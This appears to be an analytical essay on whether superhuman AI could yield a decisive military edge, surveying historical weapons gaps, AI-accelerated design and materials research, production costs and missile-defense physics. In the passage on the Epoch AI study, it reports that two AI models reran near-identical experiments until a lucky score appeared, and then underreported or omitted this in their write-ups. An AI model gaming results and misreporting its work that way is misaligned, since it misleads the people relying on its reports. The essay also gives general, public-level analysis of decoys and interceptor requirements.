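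The Me 262's ninefold edge in lethality did little for Germany, because few of the jets ever fought. Germany built about 1,400 and probably got no more than 300 into combat. Fuel was short, and the engines often lasted less than 25 hours because Germany lacked enough of the metals that jet engines need. Allied pilots learned to wait near the airfields and attack the jets as they took off or landed. The United States alone built about 96,000 aircraft in 1944.

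In *Square Peg in a Round Hole*, an essay on air attacks against missiles, secretaryrofdefenserock quotes Eisenhower's view that the invasion of Europe would have been "exceedingly difficult, perhaps impossible" had Germany perfected its V-weapons six months earlier. Once launches had begun, thousands of Allied sorties (flights by single aircraft) failed to stop them. The Germans still averaged just over 80 launches a day in the summer of 1944, nearly all of them V-1s, flying bombs that were slower and cheaper than the V-2 rocket. If Eisenhower was right, developing the weapons half a year faster would have helped Germany a great deal, though mainly because the invasion fleet had to gather in a few ports at a known time. Even then, Germany might not have won the war, because it still had to face the Soviet army.

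### The 2026 air campaign against Iran

The newest case, the 2026 war on Iran, is the only one here that involves AI. The United States and Israel attacked on February 28 and killed Iran's supreme leader. *Fury from the Skies*, a study by the French think tank Ifri, reports that the two countries flew nearly 19,000 sorties and struck some 24,000 targets in 40 days. According to Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, the American military relied on the Maven Smart System, which merges intelligence from many sources, to identify the most important targets and help choose weapons for them. The gap in aircraft was wider than in 1991. Much of Iran's fighter force dated from the 1970s, and it faced stealth aircraft.

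The American government calls the result a triumph. In the White House's *Peace Through Strength* (2026), General Dan Caine, the country's most senior officer, says that the force achieved the president's objectives of destroying Iran's missiles and drones, its navy and its defense industry. The White House, which has an interest in claiming success, also puts the damage at 150 warships and more than 85 percent of the defense industry. Some outside evidence supports the claim of military success. CSIS's *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks* found that Iranian launches fell sharply after the first few days, and the Israeli military reported that 70 percent of the missile launchers were out of action by the sixteenth day.

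But Iran kept firing. Foreign Affairs' *Losing the War of the Future* (2026) counts more than 2,200 missiles and 4,400 drones fired by the ceasefire on April 8. Iran also kept the Strait of Hormuz, the narrow outlet from the Persian Gulf that much of the world's oil passes through, effectively closed. In Breaking Defense's *Iran was the most successful failure in US airpower history* (2026), Maximilian Bremer and Kelly Grieco write that the United States won the air war above 20,000 feet with stealth and precision bombs but lost a second one near the surface, where Iranian drones costing tens of thousands of dollars each made the strait too dangerous for shipping. Iran could keep the strait closed without sinking many tankers, as long as their owners and insurers stayed afraid.

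Ifri's tally is more mixed. It counts the destruction of the navy as largely achieved, the attacks on missiles and the nuclear program as partial successes, and the attempt to bring down the government as a failure. By late August the war had become a "costly stalemate", according to Nakhoul (2026) in *Analysis-After six months, the Iran war has reached its endgame*. In mid-November Outlook India's *Iran War Stalemate* (2026) still described an American naval blockade and frozen talks.

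In *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*, longtime defense analyst John Arquilla argues that air force leaders hoped AI would finally make strategic bombing (attacks on an enemy's homeland rather than its troops in the field) win wars on its own, but that strategic bombing failed as it had in Korea and Vietnam. AI let planners go through about 500 targets a day, which Arquilla works out at under three minutes each. That left people little time to check, and he links the haste to the bombing of an elementary school on the first day. The school stood next to a military site, and old data did not show it as a school.

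Arquilla is persuasive about bombing, but the war is weak evidence about superhuman weapons design, because AI chose targets for weapons that people had designed, many of them years before. Bremer and Grieco say that at Hormuz the United States lacked mobile air defenses, aircraft that can circle for hours at low altitude, and large numbers of cheap weapons for shooting down drones. None of these is exotic, and the United States could have built them, but it had bought other things. An AI good at design might have supplied them quickly if someone had asked for them.

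Arquilla does think AI is transforming combat at the front, above all in Ukraine, where drones now find their own way to the target when Russia jams the radio link. He says they have helped slow a much larger Russian force to a daily advance shorter than that of the British at the Somme. But these drones are cheap and Ukraine makes them in great numbers, so their success does not show that quality can outweigh production. Ifri similarly finds that in the air war over Iran, production capacity and munitions stocks mattered as much as aircraft performance.

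### Broad technologies and single weapons

*Engines of Power* (2023), by the political scientists Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, argues that the deepest military changes have come from general-purpose technologies, such as the steam engine, electricity and the computer, rather than from particular weapons. These technologies change transport, factories and communications before they change battle, so their military effects are broad and slow to appear. Those effects favor countries whose whole economy has adopted the technologies.

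Several of the cases fit. Kitchener's guns reached Omdurman by steamboat and railway. The Coalition's precision weapons in 1991 grew out of decades of American work in computing and electronics. Weapons promoted as revolutionary also have a poor record. *On Optimism About New Military Technologies* describes the US Navy's rail gun, which was to fire shells more than 200 miles using electricity instead of explosive. The Navy gave it up in 2021 after 15 years and about $500 million, partly because the barrels wore out so fast. Russia's hypersonic missiles, which fly at more than five times the speed of sound and can maneuver, have done little more damage in Ukraine than ordinary ballistic missiles.

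Nuclear weapons are the obvious exception. They changed relations between great powers after 1945 more than any change in factories or railways did, and a single new weapon of that kind would be enough to break the rule. The article on optimism also warns against underestimating technology, since people tend to expect too much of it in the short run and too little in the long run.

AI fits both descriptions, because it is a general-purpose technology that could also invent particular weapons. If Ding and Dafoe are right, most of its military value will come through the economy, as cheaper engineering and more productive factories. It is less clear whether those gains will come slowly. Electricity took decades to raise productivity because people had to redesign factories around it, and advanced AI could do much of the equivalent redesigning itself.

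### Why a lead of many decades would be new

Better design did not win a major war by itself in any of these cases. The Coalition had the larger army, and the Spaniards had local allies. Kitchener had a railway, and the United States had the only industry that could make bomb material in wartime. Germany had the newest weapons but too little of everything else, and it lost. Where superior weapons did overwhelm a larger force, as at Omdurman and 73 Easting, the enemy had exposed itself to them. An advantage in battle also did not reliably bring political control, even for the atomic powers.

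But none of the cases is a fair test of the boldest claim either. The widest gaps were between states that could make modern weapons and societies that could not, and the gaps between industrial states have been small. Britain had a jet fighter in service within weeks of Germany, and the American atomic monopoly lasted four years. Even Iran, decades behind in fighter aircraft, was well ahead of the United States in producing cheap attack drones.

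Gaps in weapons technology between industrial states have been small partly because these states buy one another's machines, read the same science, and spy. More basically, they have all advanced at roughly similar speeds, so a three-year head start put a country about three years ahead. To fall 30 years behind, its rival would have had to stop advancing for nearly three decades. At the pace Aschenbrenner forecasts, a rival that started only three years late could be that far behind while working as hard as ever. No industrial state has faced that, so the small gaps of the past are poor evidence that large ones cannot happen.

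The colonial wars are then the nearest guide to what a gap of that size could do on the battlefield, and Aschenbrenner may even understate the advantage by choosing the Gulf War as his comparison. They are a worse guide to what the stronger side would gain from it, because the Khalifa could not strike London whatever happened at Omdurman, while Russia and China have nuclear missiles that can reach any American city.

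## How quickly and cheaply could an AI design become a working weapon?

To turn an idea into a working weapon, engineers work it out in calculations and simulations, then build a prototype, test it and redesign it, often many times. A company then has to set up a production line, and the armed forces have to learn to use the weapon. Superhuman AI would speed up some of these stages far more than others, and much of the difference comes from how cheaply engineers can check whether something works at each stage.

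### Ideas that are cheap to check

*Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025), a paper from the Los Alamos laboratory, makes the most optimistic case for AI's speed. It considers problems that require experts from several fields but have solutions that are easy to check. Its examples are new mathematics for breaking codes, better shaped charges (explosives that drive a jet of metal through armor) and new ways to identify underwater vehicles.

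Generous and colleagues imagine half a dozen mathematicians trying to break a code. At $20,000 a month each, the team costs about $1.4 million a year and at best has one promising idea in that time. AI agents could generate and test a thousand candidate methods in a few minutes for a few hundred dollars, an approach they call "scientific strip-mining". The AI can be far worse than the team at each attempt and still be worth running, because a single success is enough.

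That advantage shrinks quickly once checking costs money. The average cost of a success is the total cost of producing and checking an idea, divided by the chance that the idea works. Suppose an AI idea costs 30 cents to produce and one from the team costs $1.44 million. The table shows how likely the AI's idea must be to work, compared with the team's, for AI to get successes more cheaply.

| Cost of checking one idea | Success rate AI needs, relative to the team's |
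|---|---|
| Almost nothing | 1 in 4.8 million |
| $10,000 | 1 in 145 |
| $1 million | 41 percent |
| $100 million | 99 percent |

AI can succeed by trying an enormous number of designs when testing each one costs almost nothing. But if each test is a $100 million flight, generating designs cheaply saves almost nothing, and AI helps only if its ideas are better than people's. Having better ideas is a different ability from having many, though superhuman AI might well have it.

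Codebreaking is the only one of the three Los Alamos examples that can be done entirely on a computer. A shaped charge must be tested on a firing range, though one shot is cheap. A method for identifying submarines requires recordings of real submarines, preferably the enemy's.

Generous and colleagues also concede that, as far as they knew in November 2025, AI had not produced a breakthrough that could undermine American military superiority. This does little to reassure them, because a country that made such a breakthrough would keep it secret.

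### Proofs and experiments

AI's most striking research in 2026 has been in mathematics, where checking a result costs less than in almost any other field. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) cites a reported formalization of the generalized Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture connected with prime numbers, in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step of a proof. It also cites computer-checked progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (Taylor, 2026) notes that OpenAI's new results from the summer came with proofs that outsiders could check.

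AI did much worse when it had to run experiments. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, a study for the research group Epoch AI, Owen and Bye (2026) asked two leading models to invent a new way of improving an AI model after its initial training. Each had 3,000 hours of processor time and no internet access. Owen and Bye compared the results with a recent method, invented by human researchers, that neither model had seen. GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain, after adjusting for how much it slowed training. Claude Fable 5 achieved no real improvement.

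A computer could score these methods too, but each score took an expensive training run and depended partly on luck. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until one got a lucky score. Fable 5 mentioned this only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left it out. Two newer models also fell short of the human method, though they had probably seen it during training. So it was hard to carry out an idea as well as to come up with one.

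Weapons research looks more like this than like mathematics. A missile test is expensive and partly random, and the missile's designers want it to pass.

Evidence also suggests that AI can speed up research it cannot yet do alone. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes a study of the AI company Anthropic by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI improving AI.) METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times) as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's own research probably accounted for most of the change. It found no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

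When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff judged none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on easily verified tasks and its performance on open-ended ones.

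These findings are compatible if people still choose what to try and judge the results, while AI does much of the work in between. A weapons laboratory organized that way might also double its pace. That would be a large gain, but Aschenbrenner's scenario of a century of progress in under a decade would require more than a tenfold speedup.

### What simulation can replace

A good simulation makes checking a design much cheaper. Generous and colleagues point to FourCastNet, an AI weather model that runs up to 45,000 times as fast as traditional simulations, which faster computers alone would not have achieved until about 2045. They treat weather as representative of the complicated physics behind modern weapons. They also mention AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, which reached an accuracy that would not have been expected until the 2070s at the earlier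 rate of progress.

Both programs learned from a huge amount of real data. Weather models train on decades of measurements, and forecasters can check their predictions every day. AlphaFold learned from well over 100,000 protein structures that experimenters had worked out. Nobody has comparable records for flight at ten times the speed of sound, where a small change in the airflow over a vehicle can multiply the heating several times.

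Sometimes the underlying equations are accurate enough that designers don't need such records. In the 1970s Lockheed's engineers shaped the first stealth aircraft with a program that calculated how flat panels reflect radar, and measurements of a pole-mounted model confirmed the predictions. An AI could search millions of such shapes overnight.

Nuclear weapons are an intermediate case. The United States has not tested one with a nuclear explosion since 1992. It uses simulations, laboratory experiments and data from more than 1,000 earlier tests to confirm that its arsenal works. This is possible because the weapons stay close to designs it has already tested. The less a new weapon resembles tested designs, the less a simulation can establish about it. A weapon so good that a rival could not offset it with greater numbers might have little in common with those designs.

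### New materials as a test case

Materials science provides the best evidence so far of what happens when AI produces ideas far faster than people can check them. It also matters directly for weapons, since armor, stealth coatings and heat shields depend on it.

A crystal is a repeating arrangement of atoms. Chemists estimate its energy with density functional theory, an approximate calculation of how electrons are distributed around the nuclei. They compare the result with the energies of known compounds, and mixtures of compounds, that contain the same elements in the same overall proportions. If none has a lower energy, the crystal should not break down, and databases list it as stable. AI models trained on past calculations can estimate the energies of new arrangements, so researchers can search millions and run the full calculation only on the most promising.

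In November 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind reported that a system called GNoME had found 2.2 million new structures in this way, nearly 400,000 of them stable. Generous and colleagues note that finding that many stable structures would have taken more than a century at the earlier rate of about 2,500 a year.

Two materials chemists, Cheetham and Seshadri (2024), criticized the list in *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?*. They found that about one in nine of its 384,870 entries contained a highly radioactive element. One such element is actinium, and a ton of uranium yields less than a milligram of it. The chemists also picked ten entries at random and matched every one to a known structure with similar elements swapped in.

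They also found a systematic error. The calculations model each crystal at absolute zero, where atoms of two similar metals can settle into separate, regular positions. In a hot furnace, the same atoms usually mix at random. Many of the predicted crystals were therefore ordered versions of disordered compounds that chemists could already make or could easily have guessed.

Cheetham and Seshadri also object to the word "materials", because chemists normally use it for a compound that has shown some use, and the two found little evidence of that. But they welcome a longer list of compounds, since most past breakthroughs came from exploring compounds that people had already made.

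Critics say many of the supposedly new crystals duplicate known ones. In December 2025 the chemistry magazine C&EN described calls for the journal to retract the paper, in *AI makes mistakes with duplicate structures that haunt crystallography databases*. DeepMind has said it stands by all its claims, Silicon Republic reported.

### Making the predicted compounds

The A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, California, was meant to show that machines could also do the checking. In 2023 its researchers reported that it had made 41 new compounds out of 58 targets in 17 days. Other chemists reexamined the x-ray data and concluded that none was new. They thought about two thirds were probably known compounds with disordered atoms, and most of the rest had appeared in earlier papers.

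Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues have since corrected the paper. Their *Author Correction* explains that "new" meant new to the prediction system, not necessarily new to science. They removed one compound that had been in the system's training data, reanalyzed the other 40 by hand and confirmed 36.

A critic told the magazine Chemistry World that a knowledgeable person still has to work out what an autonomous laboratory has made. Gerbrand Ceder, who runs the A-Lab, agreed that a person could analyze the samples better, but said the aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory could do.

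In a stricter test in November 2026, Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues tried to make 34 compounds that large databases list as stable or nearly so, melting the ingredients of each together with an electric arc (*Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions*). Only three were new compounds with a predicted structure. Ten came out disordered, and many of the others separated into several substances.

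Another method might have produced some of the compounds that the researchers failed to make. Results also vary greatly from one kind of compound to another. Di Gianluca and colleagues describe one team that made 15 of its 16 predicted compounds, all from a single well-understood chemical family, and another that tried 15 sulfides and selenides and made none. *A Synthesizability-Guided Pipeline for Materials Discovery* (2025) describes an AI trained to pick out compounds that a laboratory could make. The researchers who used it still failed with 56 percent of their targets, and many of the compounds they did make were not new.

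AI predictions could improve quickly here because some mistakes are easy to spot in advance. Di Gianluca and colleagues also used a model that estimates, from the chemical formula alone, how likely a compound is to be disordered. It estimated a probability of 20 percent or less for their three new compounds and more than 50 percent for most of the ten that came out disordered. But it also gave low probabilities to many compounds that separated into several substances, so it would have caught only one kind of failure.

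More data would help too. In *The data-only illusion in materials discovery*, Smit and Garcia (2026) attribute the field's slow progress to scarce data and the difficulty of synthesis, and argue that AI has to be combined with deep chemical knowledge.

Robots are starting to supply that data. According to Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?*, the A-Lab now runs experiments about 100 times as fast as a human researcher, although people still decide what to test and may get an alert when a rack jams. In another project, an OpenAI agent directed more than 36,000 chemical reactions in a robotic laboratory owned by Ginkgo Bioworks and cut the cost of producing a protein by 40 percent compared with a published benchmark.

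Experiments like these fit on a tray and finish within hours or days, but running more of them may not bring breakthroughs. Andrew Beam of Lila Sciences, a start-up that builds AI for scientific reasoning, told Scientific American that most Nobel-level discoveries are limited by intelligence rather than by the number of experiments. Beam has an interest in saying so, but if he is right, superhuman AI could make major discoveries from existing data.

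### From a compound to armor

After a compound is made, it still needs much more work to become something useful. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) recommends that studies state whether they report a design, a material that has been made, a measured property or a claim that others have confirmed. Nearly all of the 400,000 structures are designs.

A material's properties also depend on how people make it. Steel with the same iron and carbon content can be soft or very hard depending on how fast it cools. *Beyond Structure* (2026) therefore argues that AI should learn to predict a material's properties from the way it is made as well as from its crystal structure.

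One excellent property is not enough to make a material good armor. Boron carbide is one of the hardest materials known, is much lighter than steel, and stops many rifle bullets well. But when something hits it fast enough, thin bands of its crystal structure collapse and it loses much of its strength. Someone looking up its hardness in a database would not have guessed this. A tank also needs armor that comes in large plates, survives several hits and is affordable.

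Heat shields for hypersonic weapons raise similar problems. Hafnium carbide melts at about 3,900 degrees Celsius, one of the highest melting points of any compound, but it reacts with oxygen in hot air and cracks easily. A stealth coating has to absorb radar waves over a wide range of frequencies while staying thin, light and firmly attached to an aircraft in heavy rain. The US Air Force had to keep its early B-2 stealth bombers in climate-controlled hangars to protect their surfaces.

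AI can at least rule out many bad candidates before anyone builds them. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, is funding software that judges whether a scientific claim is feasible. Scientific American's *DARPA's AI is built to call BS on wild weapons claims* gives the example of a rival that says it has self-repairing armor. If the literature or a simulation shows that the material would melt on a hot day in the jungle, the claim fails. In the first trial, on materials science, the software reached "moderate" agreement with human experts, which was DARPA's goal. One researcher recalled that the experts changed their assessments 19 percent of the time after seeing the software's analysis.

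This kind of screening could save years of work on materials that would have failed. It cannot show that the remaining materials will work, because they may fail due to a property nobody has measured.

### Test and redesign

The heat shield of NASA's Orion spacecraft is an example of such a problem. NASA made it from an updated version of a material that had protected the Apollo capsules, and tested it on the ground in jets of extremely hot gas. On Orion's flight around the Moon in 2022, pieces of the charred surface broke off in more than 100 places. Engineers took about two years to find the cause. Gas had built up inside the material during a phase of the descent when the heating was milder than in the ground tests. The stronger heating in those tests had made the surface porous enough for gas to escape.

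Better analysis might have predicted this, since the physics was not new. AI might have found the cause in weeks rather than years, but the engineers would still have needed another test to be sure.

How much AI can shorten a weapons program depends on how much of the program's time goes to design rather than building and testing. Suppose a new missile needs ten rounds of redesign, and each round takes four months of design work and two months of building and testing. The whole program takes five years. If AI did the design work instantly, building and testing would still take 20 months, a third of the original time.

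This is an example of Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the part of a job that cannot be sped up limits how much faster the whole job can go. Pimpale accepts in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* that the law applies here. By this reasoning, even infinitely capable AI would eventually stop speeding up development, because people could not run experiments fast enough.

AI could partly overcome this limit by needing fewer rounds. If the design succeeded on the third round, the same missile would take six months, and the program would be ten times as fast. A rich country could also build and test several versions at once. So the tenfold pace is possible in this example, but only if AI produces designs faster and gets them right much more often. The materials results suggest that this is realistic in well-understood fields and much harder in unfamiliar ones.

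Present models also have poor visual abilities and often make mistakes in reasoning about physical objects, according to Pimpale, who blames a shortage of training data rather than any permanent limit. Kelly and colleagues tested leading models on questions that people find easy, and 73 percent of the wrong answers involved visual perception. The best five models got 96 to 98 percent of the questions right on a single try, but succeeded consistently across groups of closely related questions only about 86 percent of the time. Such errors matter in engineering because a missile contains thousands of parts, and a mistake in one of them can destroy it.

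Reliability takes many tests to establish. To be 95 percent confident that a weapon fails less than once in ten uses, engineers need 29 tests in a row without a failure, and to be as confident that it fails less than once in a hundred, they need 299. Evidence from simulations and from tests of individual parts can reduce the number of tests needed, but only as far as the engineers trust that evidence.

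Skipping tests is risky. Before the Second World War, the US Navy considered its Mark 14 torpedoes, at about $10,000 each, too expensive to test properly with live warheads. In combat they ran too deep, exploded early or hit the target without exploding. The Navy didn't fix the last major fault until late 1943, nearly two years after the United States entered the war.

A weapon that would make a rival's numbers irrelevant is especially hard to test, because it has to work against everything the rival has. Pimpale's survey of objections to decisive strategic advantage includes the possibility that a new weapon will fail in its first real use. Engineers can test it against copies of enemy radars and missiles, but they cannot know how the enemy will change its tactics once the weapon appears.

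### The production line and its costs

After the tests, the weapon needs a factory. AI could design the production line, order the machines and write the instructions for workers. But the machines still have to arrive, and the line has to make parts that match the prototype's. Some programs spend most of their money on production, as the program that built the first atomic bombs did on its uranium and plutonium plants.

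Pimpale, however, sees aerospace as mostly office work. Pimpale's forecast that the cost of military hardware will fall roughly tenfold by the mid-2030s starts from the accounts of two American companies that launch satellites, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research and development takes 28 to 48 percent of their spending, mostly for engineers. Overhead, such as finance, legal work and sales, takes another 21 to 22 percent. The remaining 31 to 51 percent, called the cost of revenue, covers technicians, purchased parts and materials, and the engineers who oversee production and quality.

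If AI made all research, development and overhead free but changed nothing else, the companies would still spend 31 to 51 cents of every dollar they spend now, so their costs would fall by a factor of two to three. For a tenfold fall, the cost of revenue would also have to drop to between a fifth and a third of its present level, which requires much cheaper parts and labor.

Pimpale replies that suppliers' costs would fall too, because they also employ engineers and office workers. A star tracker, a device a satellite uses to work out which way it is pointing, can cost more than $100,000, while its camera sensor, housing and processor may cost only a few thousand. Most of the rest pays for development and testing, which the maker has to recover from few sales.

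A simple calculation shows how strong this reply can be. Suppose a company's cost of revenue is 40 cents of each dollar it spends, and AI makes the other 60 cents of work free. Some of the 40 cents pays for hands-on labor and raw materials, which we assume AI does not make cheaper. The rest buys parts, and we assume their prices fall by the same factor as the company's own costs.

| Labor and raw materials | Purchased parts | Total cost with AI | Fall in cost |
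|---|---|---|---|
| 40 cents | None | 40 cents | 2.5 times |
| 20 cents | 20 cents | 25 cents | 4 times |
| 10 cents | 30 cents | 14 cents | 7 times |
| 7 cents | 33 cents | 10 cents | About 10 times |

Costs can fall tenfold only if hands-on labor and raw materials make up no more than about 7 percent of what the company spends today. That is possible for a small satellite full of expensive electronics, but much less likely for a large rocket motor. It is impossible for a warship, which takes thousands of tons of steel and millions of hours of welding, unless robots also replace the welders. Pimpale's forecast does not assume progress in robotics, so robots could push costs down further.

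Military products may have more costs to cut than commercial ones. Pimpale points to the heavy paperwork that governments require and the higher pay of workers with security clearances, whereas an AI would need clearance only once. A government could also reduce the paperwork without AI.

The example of the two launch companies may be too optimistic for weapons that a country needs in large numbers. Suppose an interceptor costs $10 billion to develop and then $1 million each to build. If the country buys 1,000, each costs $11 million in total, and eliminating the development cost would save 91 percent. If it buys 100,000, each costs $1.1 million, and the saving would be only 9 percent. AI that mainly makes design cheaper would therefore help most with specialized weapons bought in small numbers. A country also needs cheap manufacturing to win a long spending race in interceptors or drones.

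### Getting the weapon into service

The last delays are in governments and armed forces. Kapoor and colleagues accept that AI will transform society, but expect the pace to depend more on how fast people and organizations change than on how fast AI improves. Their example is medicine, where AI may find drugs quickly but clinical trials still take years. They call such a bottleneck the starting point for analysis and ask, for instance, whether computer simulations could speed up drug testing.

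The US Navy began building its first Columbia-class missile submarine in 2020 and expects to finish it in 2031. Generous and colleagues add that even modest changes to a nuclear warhead typically take about a decade. They worry that an adversary with AI could find ways to defeat these weapons faster than the United States could modify them. But a military that takes this long to build or modify weapons would also be slow to field the ones its own AI designed.

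Some of this delay is a matter of choice. Lockheed's U-2 spy plane flew in August 1955, about eight months after President Eisenhower approved the project. The F-35 fighter took almost 14 years from the main development contract to its first operational squadron. The F-35 is far more complicated, but it also had to satisfy three American services and several foreign governments. A government that feared losing a war, or saw a brief chance to win one, could set aside many of its rules and accept more accidents.

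Software and cheap drones are easier to change. *Offset X Evolved* (2025), from SCSP, a Washington group that studies technological competition, argues that a force able to improve its weapons and tactics overnight will crush one stuck in a procurement cycle of several years. That is plausible for code that a military can send to thousands of drones at once. But updating code quickly does not make a submarine faster to build, and crews still need time to practice with equipment that keeps changing.

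Pimpale estimates that a country with a large enough lead in AI would need two to five years to build the satellites, missiles and interceptors for a disarming first strike, all of which use technologies that people already understand. Construction could therefore take up most or all of a lead of two or three years.

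## Could missile defense become nearly perfect?

In 1983 Ronald Reagan proposed a shield that would ultimately make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete", according to the Heritage Foundation's *Missile Defense for the 21st Century*. In 2025 Donald Trump launched a successor, now called Golden Dome, aimed at "forever ending" the missile threat, as Moric reports in *Dome of Delusion* (2025). If such a shield worked, a rival would gain nothing by building more missiles, even ten times as many.

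No missile defense has come close to perfect so far. The American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025), a study by a group of physicists and engineers, estimates that the United States has spent more than $400 billion on missile defense since 1957. It concludes that none of the resulting systems has proved effective against a realistic attack by intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs, which fly more than 5,500 kilometers). The group expected American defenses to remain weak for 15 years, even against an attack of only one to ten missiles from North Korea.

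That forecast is based on the usual pace of engineering. At the pace Aschenbrenner imagines, 15 years of progress would take about 18 months. The answer therefore depends heavily on which obstacles come from unfinished engineering and which come from physics.

### Three chances to stop a missile

A ballistic missile fires its engines only at the start of its flight and then coasts, like a thrown stone. The trip from North Korea to Boston takes about 40 minutes.

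A missile's boost phase, when its engines burn, lasts three to five minutes. The bright flame is easy to see, and the warheads are still on board, so one hit can stop all of them. But an interceptor launched from the ground, a ship or an aircraft usually has to start within about 500 kilometers of the intercept point and launch less than a minute after sensors detect the missile. The United States could not realistically base interceptors that close to missile silos deep inside Russia or China, so it would have to put them in orbit.

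In the midcourse phase, which lasts 20 to 30 minutes, the warheads separate and coast through space. The defender has more time but has to find the warheads among spent rocket stages, debris and decoys. The kill vehicle, the part of an interceptor that steers itself into the target, then has to hit an object about a meter long moving at more than seven kilometers per second.

The terminal phase begins when the warhead reenters the atmosphere and lasts about a minute at most. Air resistance strips away light decoys, but only in the last ten seconds or so. Interceptors have to be very close to the warhead's target, so each site can protect only a city or a military base. The attacker can also aim many warheads at one city, while the defender has to spread its interceptors over all its cities.

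### How little leakage is little enough?

A defense that stops 99 percent of warheads lets through about ten out of 1,000, and its chance of stopping all 1,000 is about 1 in 23,000. To have a 90 percent chance of stopping them all, it can miss only about 1 warhead in 10,000 on average.

In theory, firing several interceptors at each warhead could make missile defense nearly perfect. If each interceptor hits 80 percent of the time, and one miss doesn't make another more likely, two interceptors both miss 4 percent of the time, and six all miss about once in 16,000 times. The table shows how many such interceptors a defender needs for a 90 percent chance that no warhead gets through.

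| Warheads launched | Highest acceptable leakage | Interceptors per warhead | Total interceptors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 95 | 3 | 30 |
| 200 | 1 in 1,900 | 5 | 1,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 9,500 | 6 | 6,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 95,000 | 8 | 80,000 |

Better design would help a lot. If each interceptor hit 99 percent of the time, two per warhead would be enough against 1,000 warheads. The defender could also fire one interceptor, check whether it hit, and fire again only if it missed. With interceptors that hit 80 percent of the time, this method would use about 1,250 interceptors on average against 1,000 warheads, instead of 6,000.

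All these figures assume that each miss is independent of the others, but in practice many would not be. The American Physical Society points out that extra interceptors do not help if they share a design flaw or if none of them can tell the warhead from the objects around it. If the sensors mistake one warhead in 100 for a decoy, the defender never fires at those warheads, and ten out of 1,000 get through however many interceptors it has. Similarly, a 10 percent chance that the rival has found a trick that fools every interceptor would limit the chance of a perfect defense to 90 percent at most.

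A defender can reduce this danger by using different kinds of interceptor in each phase. If three layers each stopped 90 percent of the warheads reaching them and failed independently, one warhead in 1,000 would get through. But the layers may share sensors and software, and one layer can also make another less effective. A hit during the boost phase can leave a live warhead tumbling among pieces of its rocket, which makes it harder for the midcourse layer to find.

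It would also be very hard to know that a defense was nearly perfect. To be 95 percent confident from tests alone that leakage was below 1 in 10,000, engineers would need about 30,000 successful intercepts in a row. Ground-based Midcourse Defense, the only US system built to protect the whole country against ICBMs, has 44 interceptors in Alaska and California, and each test costs $200 million to $300 million. Of its 20 intercept tests since 1999, 11 succeeded, although the testers knew in advance what was coming and when. AI could improve the simulations that engineers use to make up for the lack of tests, but those simulations would not include a trick that nobody on the defending side had thought of.

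### Decoys in space

The cheapest way to fool a missile defense is to release balloons as decoys. Gravity accelerates heavy and light objects equally, and space has no air to slow the light ones, so a metal-coated plastic balloon follows the same path as a warhead. An attacker can make the balloon resemble a warhead on radar and in infrared, or hide the warhead inside a balloon too. If each of 1,000 warheads travels with nine convincing balloons, the defender faces 10,000 targets and, at six interceptors per target, needs about 60,000 interceptors.

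Ground-based Midcourse Defense is far from able to handle this. Its operators would fire four or five interceptors at each object that might be a warhead, so its 44 interceptors are enough for about ten objects. The kill vehicle first detects its possible targets as points of light about a minute before impact, and it cannot distinguish their shapes until the last few seconds. The decoys used in tests have been much brighter or much dimmer than the target, and engineers have programmed the interceptor with this difference in advance.

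AI could help by combining radar and infrared measurements over the whole 20 to 30 minutes of coasting. A slight wobble, or a surface that cools too quickly, might reveal that a balloon is empty. Superhuman AI could also design sharper sensors and ways to get them closer to the targets. But if a balloon with a warhead inside gives exactly the same signals as an empty one, no analysis of those signals can tell them apart.

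The defender would then have to do something to the objects and watch how they respond. The laws of physics make decoys fly like warheads when left alone, but a laser pulse or a cloud of gas might push an empty balloon off course while barely moving one with a heavy warhead inside. Doing this to thousands of objects within minutes would be a huge task. If it worked, though, the rival would have to replace very cheap, light decoys with heavy ones, each taking up weight that a warhead could have used.

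A rival could also blind the defense's sensors with a nuclear explosion. According to the American Physical Society, a one-megaton explosion at an altitude of 400 kilometers would create a cloud of electrically charged gas more than 400 kilometers wide. The radars that do most of the tracking could not follow objects in or behind the cloud, though radars at higher frequencies would be less affected. The rival could set a warhead to explode when an interceptor hit it, so a successful intercept might help the warheads that follow get through.

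### Why most orbiting interceptors would be out of range

Hitting missiles during the boost phase avoids most of the problem of balloon decoys, but leaves the defender very little time. Satellites in low orbit constantly circle the Earth, so at any moment nearly all of them are too far from the launch site to intercept the missile in time.

For the solid-fuel Hwasong-18, North Korea's fastest-burning ICBM, the American Physical Society's group assumed that the defender could fire 45 seconds after launch and had to hit the missile within 165 seconds of launch. An interceptor that accelerates to four kilometers per second covers about 400 kilometers in those two minutes. If interceptors are spread evenly between 45 degrees north and 45 degrees south, only about one in 700 will be that close to a given launch site on average. The study's estimates of the interceptors needed are higher than this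 average implies, because its method guarantees at least one in range for every missile at every moment.

| Missiles launched together | Interceptors needed if they fire automatically | Interceptors needed with 30 seconds to decide |
|---|---|---|
| One liquid-fuel Hwasong-15 | 400 | 500 |
| Ten Hwasong-15s | 4,000 | 5,500 |
| One solid-fuel Hwasong-18 | 1,600 | 3,600 |
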